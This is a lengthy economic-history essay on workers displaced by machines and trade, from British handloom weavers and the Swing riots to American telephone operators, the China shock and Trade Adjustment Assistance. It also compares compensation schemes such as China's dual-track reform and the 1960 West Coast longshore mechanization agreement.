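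Parish officials worried about the cost of poor relief may have exaggerated, and farms were also hiring fewer people. But several parishes blamed the loss of spinning without being asked about it. Schneider's evidence from outside Lancashire doesn't fit an older view, quoted by Acemoglu and Johnson, that displaced spinners soon found other work, especially in weaving. That view may be true of Lancashire, where weaving was growing.

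It is less clear how much each spinner lost. Allen argues that spinners' high wages led inventors to mechanize the work, but Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, find low pay throughout. In a later reply to Allen, they add that spinners earned little even compared with other working women. Still, a small income could matter a lot to a poor family. *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023) finds that the loss probably hurt some families much more than others, depending on who lived in the household and what other work was nearby. Estimates of average wages mostly miss this, because a family that lost its income from spinning could become poorer even if the husband's pay rose.

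### The rise and fall of the handloom weavers

Men who wove cloth at home benefited from the same machines at first. In *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*, Allen describes how cheap factory yarn greatly increased the demand for weavers from the 1780s. During the boom, a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings (£2) in a four-day week. The trade was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so thousands of people took it up.

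The figures below are for the British cotton industry. Earnings are in money, without adjustment for prices.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Cotton factory workers | Weaver's weekly earnings, in shillings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | 60,000 | – |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 | 20 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 | 8.3 |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 187,000 | 6.3 (in 1830) |
| 1839 | 135,000 | 259,000 | – |
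| 1850 | 40,000 | 331,000 | – |
| 1862 | 3,000 | 452,000 | – |

Near the Lancashire town of Colne, a weaving family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 but only 12 in 1833. After paying for repairs and the rent of their looms, they had less than 8 of those 12 shillings left for food, clothing and everything else.

The power loom, which Acemoglu and Johnson blame for the fall in handloom weavers' earnings, was probably not the main cause of the early decline. Factories began to use it in the 1810s, and Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813 and about 14,000 in 1820. By 1820, the earnings of the country's 240,000 handloom weavers had already fallen by more than half. The number of weavers had grown by almost a third since 1806, which must have pushed down the price of their work. The power loom better explains the decline over the next two decades. By the mid-1820s, a boy with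 two power looms could make up to fifteen times as much cloth as a handloom weaver, and by 1833 there were at least 100,000 power looms.

By 1820, factory workers earned more than handloom weavers, yet most weavers did not move to the factories. Some wanted to keep their independence, but there were also too few factory jobs for all of them. Mill owners preferred women and children, whom they could pay less and control more easily. The number of handloom weavers did not start to fall until after 1831, partly because a man who had woven for twenty years had few other skills to sell.

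In 1819, the economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. Two years later, he added a chapter to his main book arguing that it could. Acemoglu and Johnson suspect that the weavers' distress influenced him, but they have not found any statement where he says so.

The weavers repeatedly asked Parliament for help. In 1808, the Commons rejected a bill to give them a minimum wage. Further petitions led to a committee, which heard evidence of their poverty and in 1835 recommended legal minimum rates of pay. Parliament again refused. In 1841, a royal commission concluded that the government could do very little, and advised weavers to leave the trade and keep their children out of it. Minimum pay might well have failed, since more expensive handmade cloth would have given factories another reason to buy power looms. But Parliament did not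 offer the weavers money or new work instead.

### Breaking the machines

Some workers attacked the machines. The best known were the Luddites of the Midlands and northern England, active mostly between 1811 and 1813. In Nottinghamshire, many of them objected less to new machines than to employers who paid low wages to make shoddy stockings on existing ones. The government sent thousands of soldiers, and in 1812 Parliament made breaking certain machines punishable by death. The authorities hanged seventeen men at York in January 1813, three of them for murdering a mill owner.

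The Swing riots of 1830–32 were much larger, with more than 3,000 attacks and protests in 45 counties. Rioters often targeted threshing machines, which separated grain from the rest of the plant. Laborers had done this work by hand in winter, when it provided up to half of their income.

In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines helped cause the riots. They located the machines using old newspaper advertisements and farming surveys, then compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26% of parishes with a recorded machine and 14% of those without one.

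That comparison could mislead in either direction. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, and the parishes with machines may have differed in other ways. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil. The early threshing machines were worth using only for wheat, and farmers usually grew less wheat on Britain's heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil, and far fewer riots. Before 1830, heavy soil had made no clear difference to unrest.

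Caprettini and Voth estimate from this that each additional recorded machine led to about 6.5 more incidents. The effect of each actual machine may be much smaller, because they found an advertisement for a threshing machine in only 11% of the parishes where rioters attacked one. If they missed machines at about the same rate elsewhere, each actual machine would account for less than one incident. The evidence that machines contributed to the riots is strong, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

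Nearby jobs seem to have reduced the anger. In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing center, the link between machines and riots was about a third as strong as in the rest. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed most of the common land, so that laborers could no longer keep animals there. These results rest on simpler comparisons that do not use soil data, and Caprettini and Voth call them suggestive.

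The government again sent troops. Its special courts passed 252 death sentences, but the authorities hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia. The riots may still have slowed mechanization. A 2017 draft of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that the affected areas adopted technology and filed patents more slowly for decades.

### Who received compensation

In 1833, two years before it refused to set minimum pay for the weavers, Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire. It gave slave owners £20 million in compensation, or roughly £25 for each of the 800,000 people they had enslaved. The total was about 40% of the government's usual annual spending. The enslaved people received nothing, and most of them had to keep working for their former owners without pay for part of each week until 1838.

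The same £20 million would have provided about £94 for every handloom weaver in the cotton industry in 1833, or almost six years' earnings at the 1830 rate. Instead, weavers helped pay the slave owners, because the government raised most of its revenue from taxes on goods such as tea, sugar and beer. In 1834, Parliament also made it harder for poor people to get help from their parishes. According to Humphries and Schneider, Parliament had investigated the distress of hand spinners in Lancashire in 1780, but the government did nothing. One booklet that year proposed taxing the machines because they replaced workers, which Schneider thinks may be the first proposal for an automation tax.

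One could defend compensating slave owners but not weavers on the principle, found in the American Fifth Amendment, that the government must pay for property it takes. Parliament itself ended slavery, whereas the weavers lost their living to competition. But the state had also weakened the weavers' position by banning unions from 1799 to 1824. The principle also cannot explain why enslaved people received nothing, since the law had allowed others to take their labor and freedom for generations.

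The distribution of power explains the payments better. The law treated enslaved people as property, and their owners included members of both houses of Parliament and controlled colonial assemblies that could obstruct abolition. Fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832, and that year's reform still excluded most weavers. Enslaved people could not vote, but a large uprising in Jamaica in 1831–32 had helped convince Parliament that slavery could not last.

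The slave owners also avoided the commitment problem. Parliament paid them a fixed sum that it could not easily take back, and it had little reason to fear that they would bring slavery back in Britain's colonies. A weaver would have needed help for years from governments he had no say in choosing.

This is only one comparison, and abolition was very different from the introduction of a machine. But it is a reason not to assume that compensation will go to the people who lose the most. Parliament paid the people whose cooperation it needed, and the power loom could be introduced without the weavers' consent.

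### Why wages eventually rose

Allen thinks wages rose because capital had caught up with technology. His model fits the timing well, but it explains a fall and recovery in labor's share of income that may not have happened. If Crafts is right about labor's share, wages grew slowly before 1830 mainly because productivity did too. He estimates that steam power added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830, compared with 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870. Output per worker and real wages both started growing much faster after 1830. Capital could still have mattered, since using steam on a large scale required expensive engines and railways.

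Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on new kinds of work. The power loom mostly took over tasks that weavers already did, whereas railways and heavy industry also needed people for repairs, design and office work. They date the widespread creation of such jobs to after about 1850, but it may have begun earlier. Crafts cites figures showing lower-middle-class families grew from 8.6% of all families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846. But this growth did not help weavers who lacked the schooling or money to become clerks or shopkeepers.

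Acemoglu and Johnson also argue that workers got a larger share once they could vote and bargain together. This is plausible for the later nineteenth century, when many working men in towns gained the vote in 1867 and laws of 1871 and 1875 gave unions much firmer legal protection. If the vote makes promises to workers more credible, as Acemoglu and Robinson argue, the benefits should have lasted. But wages had been rising for about thirty years by 1867, so neither change can explain why the rise began.

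Schooling also seems to have spread too late to explain why wages began to rise. Allen finds little increase in literacy or school attendance during the industrial revolution. If employers had been short of educated workers, skilled workers' pay should have risen faster than other workers', but it did not. Parliament made elementary school compulsory only in 1880. Education could have helped wages keep rising after that, when more jobs required reading and arithmetic.

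Cheaper food also helped. Parliament repealed the Corn Laws in 1846, and large imports of American grain lowered the price of bread after 1870. Allen considers this secondary because his model produces the rise in wages without it. However, the model is less accurate after 1860, when Britain traded more with the rest of the world. Emigration probably raised wages too, by reducing competition for jobs.

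Wages most likely began to rise because of faster productivity growth and the accompanying investment. Unions and the vote probably had more influence on how employers and workers divided the later gains. These political changes came too late to protect the cotton industry's handloom weavers, since only about 3,000 remained by 1862.

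## What displaced workers lost and what they were paid in the United States

Economists have used American census returns and payroll data to follow the same people for ten years or more after a machine, a layoff or a surge of imports ended their jobs. By comparison, historians have few records of what happened to individual British weavers after they left their looms.

### Telephone operators

In 1920, about 4% of young, white, American-born working women were telephone operators, who connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, was the country's largest employer of women. Over the next two decades, it installed dial telephones and mechanical switches in over half of the network, replacing most of the local operators there.

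*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) studied 2,845 cities with up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched to dial telephone service by 1940. Larger cities generally switched earlier, but some of the timing looks almost accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, in 1939. When a city switched, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50–80% almost immediately.

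Women usually changed their names when they married, which makes them hard to trace from one census to the next, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that genealogists had posted online. They compared operators with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighborhood, in cities that switched during the decade and cities that did not.

Automation made operators 8 percentage points less likely to still be in that occupation ten years later, a fall of about a third. Those who had been over 25 were also about 7 points less likely to have any job. The effect on younger women's employment was smaller and less certain. Operators from the automated cities who were still working were in occupations that paid about 5% less. This figure uses the typical pay for each occupation in 1940, so it misses any pay cut within an occupation.

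These averages are modest partly because up to 40% of operators left each year anyway. The losses were probably much larger for women who had planned to stay. In a government survey published in 1933, 78 operators described their situation a year after they were displaced. Telephone companies had rehired 18 and other industries had hired 33, leaving 27 in neither group. Many had spent time unemployed and then earned less.

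Young women who reached working age after the switch did better. They were about as likely to have a job as earlier cohorts, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small decline in employment. Among those with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as typists and secretaries rose by 0.5 points and the share working in restaurants rose by 0.8. Their occupations paid about 1% less on average, and about 2% less for those aged 16 to 20.

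These women had not spent years learning a job that no longer existed. Employers also hired more of them as secretaries, and most of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had not employed secretaries before. But in cities where the Great Depression was most severe, young women's employment fell after automation, so the smooth adjustment seems to have depended on other employers wanting to hire.

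Telephone companies typically raised customers' rates when they introduced dial service, citing the cost of the equipment to justify the increase.

### What a layoff costs

The standard study of layoffs is *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan. They followed Pennsylvania workers who had spent at least six years with one employer and left during a mass layoff in the 1980s. About three years before they left, their earnings began to fall relative to those of similar workers who kept their jobs. Five years after leaving, they still earned about 25% less than they otherwise would have.

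Steven Davis and Till von Wachter added up laid-off workers' lost earnings over 20 years, giving less weight to later years. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), they found that men with at least three years at a larger company lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings if they were laid off when national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years' earnings if it was above 8%.

In 2020, Marta Lachowska, Alexandre Mas and Stephen Woodbury used records of hours and pay from Washington State during the Great Recession to examine why displaced workers had lasting earnings losses. Lower hourly wages explained most of the loss. About 70% of the displaced workers moved to employers that generally paid at least as well as their old ones, but they still took substantial pay cuts, apparently because they had lost jobs that suited them unusually well.

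J. Carter Braxton and Bledi Taska estimated in 2023 that technological change accounts for 45% of the fall in earnings after a job loss. When new jobs in a worker's old occupation require skills she doesn't have, she often moves to a lower-paying occupation that still uses the skills she has.

These estimates are high for displaced workers in general, because long-serving employees have the most to lose and many studies compare them with people who stayed employed throughout. Pawel Krolikowski showed in 2018 that estimated losses are smaller when the comparison group includes people who left their jobs later. Even so, researchers have found lasting losses in many places and periods, and this basic finding is among the most secure in labor economics.

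### Imports from China

In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared American commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people both live and work. Areas that specialized in products such as furniture or toys faced far more Chinese competition than others. To separate the effect of China's growth from that of changes in American demand, they used China's exports to other rich countries. They attributed about a quarter of the decline in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports.

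Most economists had expected workers to move to other industries or places. *The China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2016) reports that wages in the affected areas remained depressed and unemployment high for at least a decade after the competition began.

The newest follow-up, *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), uses Census Bureau records from 43 states for 2000 to 2019 to separate what happened to places from what happened to their workers. The table compares an area whose exposure to Chinese imports was one standard deviation above average with an average area. The first five rows show extra jobs gained or lost per 100 working-age residents in 2000.

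| | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Jobs held by people without a college degree | −0.9 | +0.2 |
| Jobs in high-paying industries | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Share of working-age people with a job, in percentage points | −1.4 | −1.0 |

A loss of 1.4 jobs per 100 residents is about one in seven of the manufacturing jobs that existed in 2000. By 2019 the exposed areas had more than replaced them, mostly in health care, schools, shops and restaurants. But the population had grown faster than the number of jobs, so the share of people working was still lower. (The 2019 figure for that share is uncertain enough that the true difference could be zero.)

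The new jobs went largely to people other than the displaced workers. Many went to young adults who had been children in 2000 and to immigrants in their first American jobs. Job growth was strongest among women, Hispanic and Asian workers, and college graduates. Like the young women who became typists instead of operators, these people had no career in the old industry to lose.

People who had worked in manufacturing in 2000 were less likely to move away from an exposed area than from other areas. By 2019 their employment rate had almost recovered, but more of them had left manufacturing for lower-paying industries. Workers with low initial pay did worst. Among middle earners who kept manufacturing jobs in the same area, fewer rose into the top third of earners. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Jae Song estimated in an earlier study that between 1992 and 2007, a worker in a heavily exposed industry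 lost about 46% of one year's pay compared with a worker in a lightly exposed one.

The exposed areas may have recovered partly because of federal money. Autor and colleagues suggest that as former factory workers stayed in these areas and aged, Social Security and Medicare paid for services that younger people provided. They offer this as an idea for further research.

### National gains and the critics

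All these figures compare some places with others. A benefit that reached everyone, such as cheaper clothing, would not show up in them.

Those benefits may have been large. Xavier Jaravel and Erick Sager estimated in 2019 that trade with China lowered prices enough to give American consumers about $400,000 for each job it displaced. Part of this gain came from American firms that cut their profit margins to compete, so that part was a transfer within the country. Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro estimated a much lower net gain. In their 2019 model, China's growth eliminated about 550,000 American manufacturing jobs and raised overall welfare by 0.2%. Consumer spending was about $10 trillion in 2007, so a 0.2% gain is roughly $20 billion a year, or $36,000 a year for each lost job.

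On either estimate, the winners could have compensated the losers, so trade with China was a potential Pareto improvement. Simon Galle, Andrés Rodríguez-Clare and Moises Yi also found that people gained on average, but that some groups lost up to five times the average gain.

Other economists dispute the size of the net job loss. Robert Feenstra, Hong Ma and Yuan Xu found in 2019 that growing American exports created almost as many jobs between 1991 and 2011 as Chinese imports destroyed. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, using Census data on individual workplaces, found that manufacturing losses in less educated areas came with gains in services elsewhere, especially on the coasts, and saw little sign of a net national loss.

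These critics make a good case that the country as a whole lost fewer jobs than early estimates implied. But a new office job in Seattle didn't restore the income of a furniture worker in North Carolina, and the evidence on individual workers shows that many never caught up.

### Imports and machines

The China shock was a trade shock, so it is an imperfect guide to automation. Imports can close every factory in a town within a few years, and much of the income from making the goods then goes to another country. A machine may take over only some tasks, and its owner and many of the people who buy what it makes may live nearby.

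Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared the effects of Chinese imports and computerization in *Untangling Trade and Technology* (2015). Areas exposed to Chinese imports lost employment overall. Areas with many jobs that computers could take over lost middle-paid work, but their total employment did not clearly fall. The data cover an earlier generation of software that mainly took over routine tasks, so they don't show that more capable systems would have as little effect on total employment.

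The experience of individual workers applies better to other transitions. The layoff studies include people who lost their jobs for many reasons, while telephone operators were replaced by a machine. In both cases, long-serving workers bore losses and newcomers did fairly well. But newcomers could find it harder to recover if a technology also replaced the entry-level jobs they now take.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance

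Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs to trade. It was part of a package to win labor's support for international trade negotiations, according to *Costs and Benefits of Trade Adjustment Assistance* (Aho and Bayard, 1984). The government did not approve any group of workers until 1969. Later Congresses were free to change what labor had been promised. Congress loosened the rules in 1974 and tightened them in 1981 after claims from car and steel workers soared, according to the Cato Institute.

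Workers, a union or an employer had to petition the Labor Department, which investigated whether imports or a move abroad had contributed importantly to the job losses. If it found that they had, the workers covered by the petition could get free training, and cash payments once their ordinary unemployment benefits ran out. Before 2009, a worker in full-time training could receive up to 104 weeks of payments, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance*. Some older workers who took lower-paid jobs could instead receive part of the difference in wages. Workers who lost their jobs to machines did not qualify, and the Century Foundation has proposed extending the program to workers displaced by technology.

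Very little of this money reached the areas that China's exports hit. *The China Syndrome* estimated what happened in an area for every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker:

| Effect of $1,000 in extra imports per worker | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Wage income, per working-age adult | −549 |
| All government payments to individuals, per resident | +58 |
| Disability benefits, per resident | +8.40 |
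| Unemployment benefits, per resident | +3.42 |
| TAA, per resident | +0.23 |

Government payments replaced roughly a tenth of the lost wages, and Trade Adjustment Assistance provided less than half a cent of every dollar of those payments. Most of the money came from programs Congress had created for other purposes, such as medical care, pensions and disability benefits. To get disability benefits, a worker had to show that she was unable to work, which gave her a strong reason not to look for another job.

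### Whether the training worked

Labor Department investigators differed in how readily they approved petitions, and a group could not choose its investigator. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Hyman (2018) therefore compared similar workers whose petitions happened to go to lenient or strict investigators, using records for more than 300,000 displaced workers. He found that approval raised earnings by a total of about $50,000 over ten years, even though workers earned less while training. The yearly advantage had faded by the end of the decade.

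An official evaluation by Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012), *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, was much less favorable. They matched participants with similar people who had claimed unemployment benefits. In the fourth year after losing their jobs, participants earned about $3,300 less than the comparison group. The Heritage Foundation cites this study and three earlier ones as evidence of a consensus that TAA did not work.

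Hyman's method is more convincing. In the matched study, people who found a good job quickly had no reason to enter a two-year training course, so participants may have had worse prospects than their matches in ways the data did not capture. Many participants also finished training during the Great Recession, and four years left little time for the training to pay off. However, Hyman's result applies mainly to borderline petitions, the only ones where the choice of investigator mattered, so it doesn't show that training would help everyone as much.

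Hyman and two colleagues later studied the wage payments for older workers by comparing people just above and just below the age cutoff of 50. Eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years. The government recovered much or all of the cost by collecting more in taxes and spending less on unemployment benefits.

The Labor Department's authority to approve new groups of workers for Trade Adjustment Assistance ended on July 1, 2022. Workers already approved could keep their benefits, but Congress did not renew the program despite several proposals. In 2026, a worker who loses her job to imports therefore appears to have little to rely on beyond ordinary unemployment insurance and general training programs. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) draws on the program's history for a debate about AI.

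### One worker's loss

Suppose a man earning $50,000 a year loses his job in a mass layoff and his losses match Davis and von Wachter's averages. Many states pay unemployment benefits of about half of previous wages for up to 26 weeks, with a weekly cap that might lower his payments.

| | Unemployment below 6% | Unemployment above 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Lost earnings over 20 years | $70,000 | $140,000 |
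| Half pay for 26 weeks | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| Share of loss covered | 18% | 9% |
| Half pay for 104 weeks, as under TAA | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Share of loss covered | 71% | 36% |

The TAA rows make the program look better than it was, because he could collect the full amount only by spending two years in training instead of earning. If the training raised his earnings by as much as Hyman estimates, he might recover most of the smaller loss, but few displaced workers enrolled.

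Ordinary support can be more or less generous than this. Congress usually extends unemployment benefits in a deep recession, and after 2008 some workers could claim them for 99 weeks. But Florida pays at most $275 a week and can stop after 12 weeks when unemployment is low. That comes to at most $3,300, or less than 5% of the $70,000 loss.

### Denmark

In Denmark, employers can dismiss workers easily, but unemployed workers get generous support, an arrangement known as "flexicurity". Workers who belong to an unemployment insurance fund can receive up to 90% of their previous pay for up to two years. The maximum is usually around 20,000 kroner a month, or roughly $3,000, so a worker who had earned $50,000 and was out of work for a year would get about $36,000, nearly three times the $12,500 in the American example. The state also requires unemployed people to meet advisers and take part in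 training or other programs. Denmark has spent close to 2% of its national income on such programs in many recent years, compared with about 0.1% in the United States.

Danish workers also lose less in the first place. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Antoine Bertheau and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to seven European countries. Workers in Denmark and Sweden had the smallest earnings losses. Those in Italy, Spain and Portugal lost about three times as much, mainly because they were less likely to find another job.

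This comparison can't show that support caused the difference. Denmark had lower unemployment than southern Europe for much of the period, and employers may hire more freely where they can dismiss workers easily. The study also leaves out the United States, and American estimates come from different samples and methods.

A Danish experiment in 2005–06 provides better evidence about one part of the system. Officials gave some newly unemployed people earlier and more frequent meetings and programs, and others the usual help. Brian Krogh Graversen and Jan van Ours found that half of the first group had left unemployment within 11.5 weeks, compared with 14 weeks for the second. Some people apparently found work faster to avoid the compulsory programs, so the result doesn't show that training made them more productive.

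Denmark's support did not fully protect workers from Chinese competition either. Hale Utar studied Danish textile and clothing workers after Europe removed its limits on Chinese imports in the 2000s. Workers at the most exposed companies lost earnings and spent less time employed over the following years, and many had trouble settling into service jobs. Benefits replaced part of their income while they were unemployed but did not make up for lower pay once they were working again.

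## Transitions arranged so that few people lost

Denmark supports workers after they lose their jobs. In a few other transitions, governments or employers protected the likely losers in advance, either by letting them keep what they had or by paying them to accept the change. These cases are the best support for a forecast that everyone will gain, although most left some people out.

### China's two prices

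Until the late 1970s, Chinese planners told farms and factories how much to deliver, to whom and at what price. As the government introduced markets, it kept many of these orders but let producers sell anything beyond them at a price they agreed with the buyer. A mill could therefore sell the same steel at two prices. Lau, Qian and Roland (2000), in *Reform without Losers*, model this "dual-track" system and show how it can make a market efficient without creating losers.

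Suppose the plan requires steel mills to deliver 60 tons at $40 a ton. The first ton costs almost nothing to make and each additional ton costs $1 more, so the hundredth costs $100. Buyers would pay almost $200 for the first ton and $1 less for each one after that, so the hundredth is worth $100 to them. The total gain is therefore largest at 100 tons. In the table, the buyers' gain is what the steel is worth to them minus what they pay.

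| | Mills' profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only: 60 tons at $40 | $600 | $7,800 | $8,400 |
| Free market: 100 tons at $100 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Dual track: 60 tons at $40, 40 tons at $100 | $1,400 | $8,600 | $10,000 |

Replacing the plan with a free market would be only a potential Pareto improvement, because buyers would lose $2,800. Under the dual track, mills and buyers each gain $800 over the plan, and their combined gain is as high as in the free market.

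The planned deliveries serve as compensation. Mills give up $60 on each of the 60 tons, or $3,600 in all, and no legislature has to vote for the payment. The amount doesn't depend on what anyone does next, so a mill deciding whether to make another ton and a buyer deciding whether to use one both face the market price of $100.

The table assumes that planners gave the steel to the buyers who valued it most, but they often didn't. If a factory has the right to buy a ton at $40 but would get only $70 of value from using it, it does better to resell the ton for $100. Likewise, a mill with high costs can buy steel on the market to deliver under the plan instead of making it. Lau and colleagues conclude that enforcing the plan prevents losses, while fully freeing the market track makes the result efficient. In a companion paper, *Pareto-Improving Economic Reforms through Dual-Track Liberalization*,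 they add that the original plan must have been feasible, because a right to buy steel protects a factory only if the steel can be produced.

Chinese output in the 1980s fits this account fairly well. The state's planned grain purchases stayed near 50 million tons a year between 1978 and 1988, while the harvest grew from about 305 million tons to 394 million. Planned coal deliveries rose from 329 million tons in 1981 to 427 million in 1989, and coal outside the plan more than doubled, from 293 million to 628 million. (The return to family farming probably explains much of the growth in grain.)

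The labor market also had two tracks. Existing state employees kept their permanent jobs, while from 1986 most new recruits got fixed-term contracts. State employment grew from about 75 million in 1978 to 112 million in 1994. Over the same period, jobs in rural enterprises, which were mostly outside the plan, grew from about 28 million to 120 million.

### Where the protection failed

The gap between the two prices also let anyone with access to planned goods profit by buying at the state price and selling at the market price. Bramall, in *Chinese Transition Paths*, argues that this created a class of rich people and that much of China's present inequality began this way.

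Inequality can rise without anyone becoming poorer, so rising inequality alone doesn't refute Lau and colleagues. If the factory entitled to cheap steel sells it, nobody is worse off than under the plan. But if an official diverts the steel, the factory has to pay $100 a ton or go without. By the late 1980s, such profiteering by officials was common enough to have a name, *guandao*, and anger about it contributed to the protests of 1989. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, who also developed a "big push" model, argued in 1992 that partial reform did more damage in the Soviet Union because the state there had stopped enforcing planned deliveries.

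In *Dual Track Reforms*, Che and Facchini (2005) find that dual-track reform may waste resources or create losers unless the government controlled both prices and quantities beforehand, because people can profit by shifting their trades over time. Suppose a government had capped the price of steel at $40 without assigning anyone a quantity. Traders could buy steel at $40, store it, and sell it for $100 after the reform, and a factory that used to buy at the low price might find none left. Few countries outside the communist world had a plan detailed enough to prevent this.

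The most serious objection is that the protection of state workers did not last. In the 1990s, many state firms were losing money in competition with newer ones, and the government began to close, shrink or sell them. State employment fell from about 113 million in 1995 to 72 million in 2002. Some workers kept their jobs under a new owner, but more than 20 million were laid off, and many also lost employer-provided medical care. A man who was 25 in 1980 was too young to have retired before this happened, unlike one who was 45.

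Lau has nevertheless kept to the broader claim, telling an alumni forum that four decades of reform had left everyone better off, according to CUHK Business School's *Chinese Economic Reform*. That is hard to accept for workers who lost their jobs in middle age. The dual track does seem to have postponed most of the losses for about 15 years. By then the country was much richer and could have afforded more compensation than it paid.

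China's starting point also helped. In 1978, about 70% of its workers were in farming, so new industries could recruit people who had never had a state job to lose. The economists Jeffrey Sachs and Wing Thye Woo argued that this mattered more than the gradual pace of reform. In Russia, where most people already worked for the state, new firms would have had to draw workers out of protected jobs.

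### Buying out the rules on the West Coast docks

In 1960, longshoremen on the American Pacific coast agreed to let their employers use machines in return for money. Their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), had won strict rules about how to load ships. No sling could carry more than 2,100 pounds if conditions were the same as when the union negotiated the limit. Crews often had eight men in the hold, and Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* describes how four would drink coffee and play cards while the other four worked. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Improving Productivity* (1971), the rules made dock costs the highest in the country.

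The union's leaders could see that trucks and railroads were taking coastal cargo from ships. *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (Keesling, 1979) recounts that in 1957 the leaders informally decided to let employers "buy out the property rights" that the men had in these rules. This is close to the bargain the Coase theorem predicts when workers hold the initial rights.

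Under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), employers paid $5 million a year into a fund for five and a half years, on top of $1.5 million from the year before, for a total of $29 million. A fully registered longshoreman who qualified could retire with $7,920 in addition to his pension. If machinery reduced the available work, the fund would guarantee him pay for 35 hours a week. The guarantee didn't cover work lost to a fall in trade.

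Each side could penalize the other for breaking the deal. An independent arbitrator settled disputes while the men kept working. If the union broke the agreement by stopping work, employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day, roughly one day's share of the annual payment. The union could reopen most other terms every year and could strike when the agreement expired in 1966. The payments the men received for giving up their rules also began right away, so they did not have to trust a distant legislature.

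The employers were slow to buy machines at first, and some gave the men heavier loads instead. In 1963, the union's president, Harry Bridges, demanded that the employers mechanize faster. In June 1965, an arbitrator ordered them to provide more forklifts and winches, according to a history of the shipping container quoted in Air Freight News' *Can a book written about the 1960s negotiations...* (2023).

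Keesling reports these figures from the employers' association:

| Year | Hours worked, millions | Tons per hour | Labor cost per hour | Labor cost per ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 23.8 | 0.84 | $4.13 | $4.94 |
| 1966 | 26.7 | 1.17 | $5.89 | $5.02 |
| 1970 | 19.7 | 2.01 | $6.94 | $3.46 |
| 1977 | 12.0 | 4.70 | $15.53 | $3.31 |

By 1966 the men handled 40% more cargo per hour, but the labor cost per ton had hardly changed because hourly costs rose about as fast. Whether the employers saved money therefore depends on what they would have paid otherwise. At the 1960 pace and the 1966 hourly cost, labor would have cost about $7 per ton.

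Keesling cites a contemporary estimate that the employers' net gain under the first agreement was $120 million. If that figure excludes what they paid into the fund, the men's $29 million was about a fifth of the total savings. Carlsson estimates the savings at about $200 million but gives no source. The men also received ordinary wage increases, some of which they might have won anyway.

The wage guarantee never paid out. Hours rose during the first agreement, partly because of shipments for the Vietnam War, and in 1966 the fund still held about $13 million for the guarantee. Each of 8,726 men received $1,223 from it. The union then gave up the guarantee in exchange for larger retirement payments, just before containers began to transform the docks. Hours fell by more than half over the next 11 years. The union won a new guarantee, for 36 hours a week, only after a 134-day strike in 1971–72.

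Lincoln Fairley, who had been the union's research director, wrote in 1979 that nobody had been laid off. According to his figures, reported by Air Freight News, the workforce shrank between 1960 and 1970 by 10% on the West Coast and by 35% on the East and Gulf coasts, where the dockworkers' union resisted change more. Fairley had helped negotiate the agreement, and growing trade with Asia also favored the Pacific ports, but the men covered by the agreement clearly did well.

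### The men outside the agreement

The fund covered only men who were fully registered in 1960, known as A men. They ranked above B men, who paid union dues but could not vote, and casual workers, who were hired by the day. Weir (1967), in *B Men and Automation*, complains that B men, casual workers and younger union members moved almost half the cargo that paid for the fund, yet received nothing from it.

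In 1963, the union and the employers removed 82 B men from the San Francisco docks after secret hearings. More than 80% of them were black. Weir was one of the 82 and bitterly opposed Bridges, so his account is partisan. But the historian Lim also finds that they lost their jobs without just cause, and describes a 17-year legal battle.

Weir reports that the accident rate rose by 20% in the first year, while it fell slightly on the East Coast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also mentions safety problems and heavier work, and says that some younger workers called the deal an "old man's contract". Over a third of voters opposed the deal in 1960, and 42% of A men voted against the 1966 renewal. The writer Eric Hoffer, then a longshoreman, objected that his generation had no right to sell conditions it had inherited. The future longshoremen who would have held those jobs had no part in the negotiations.

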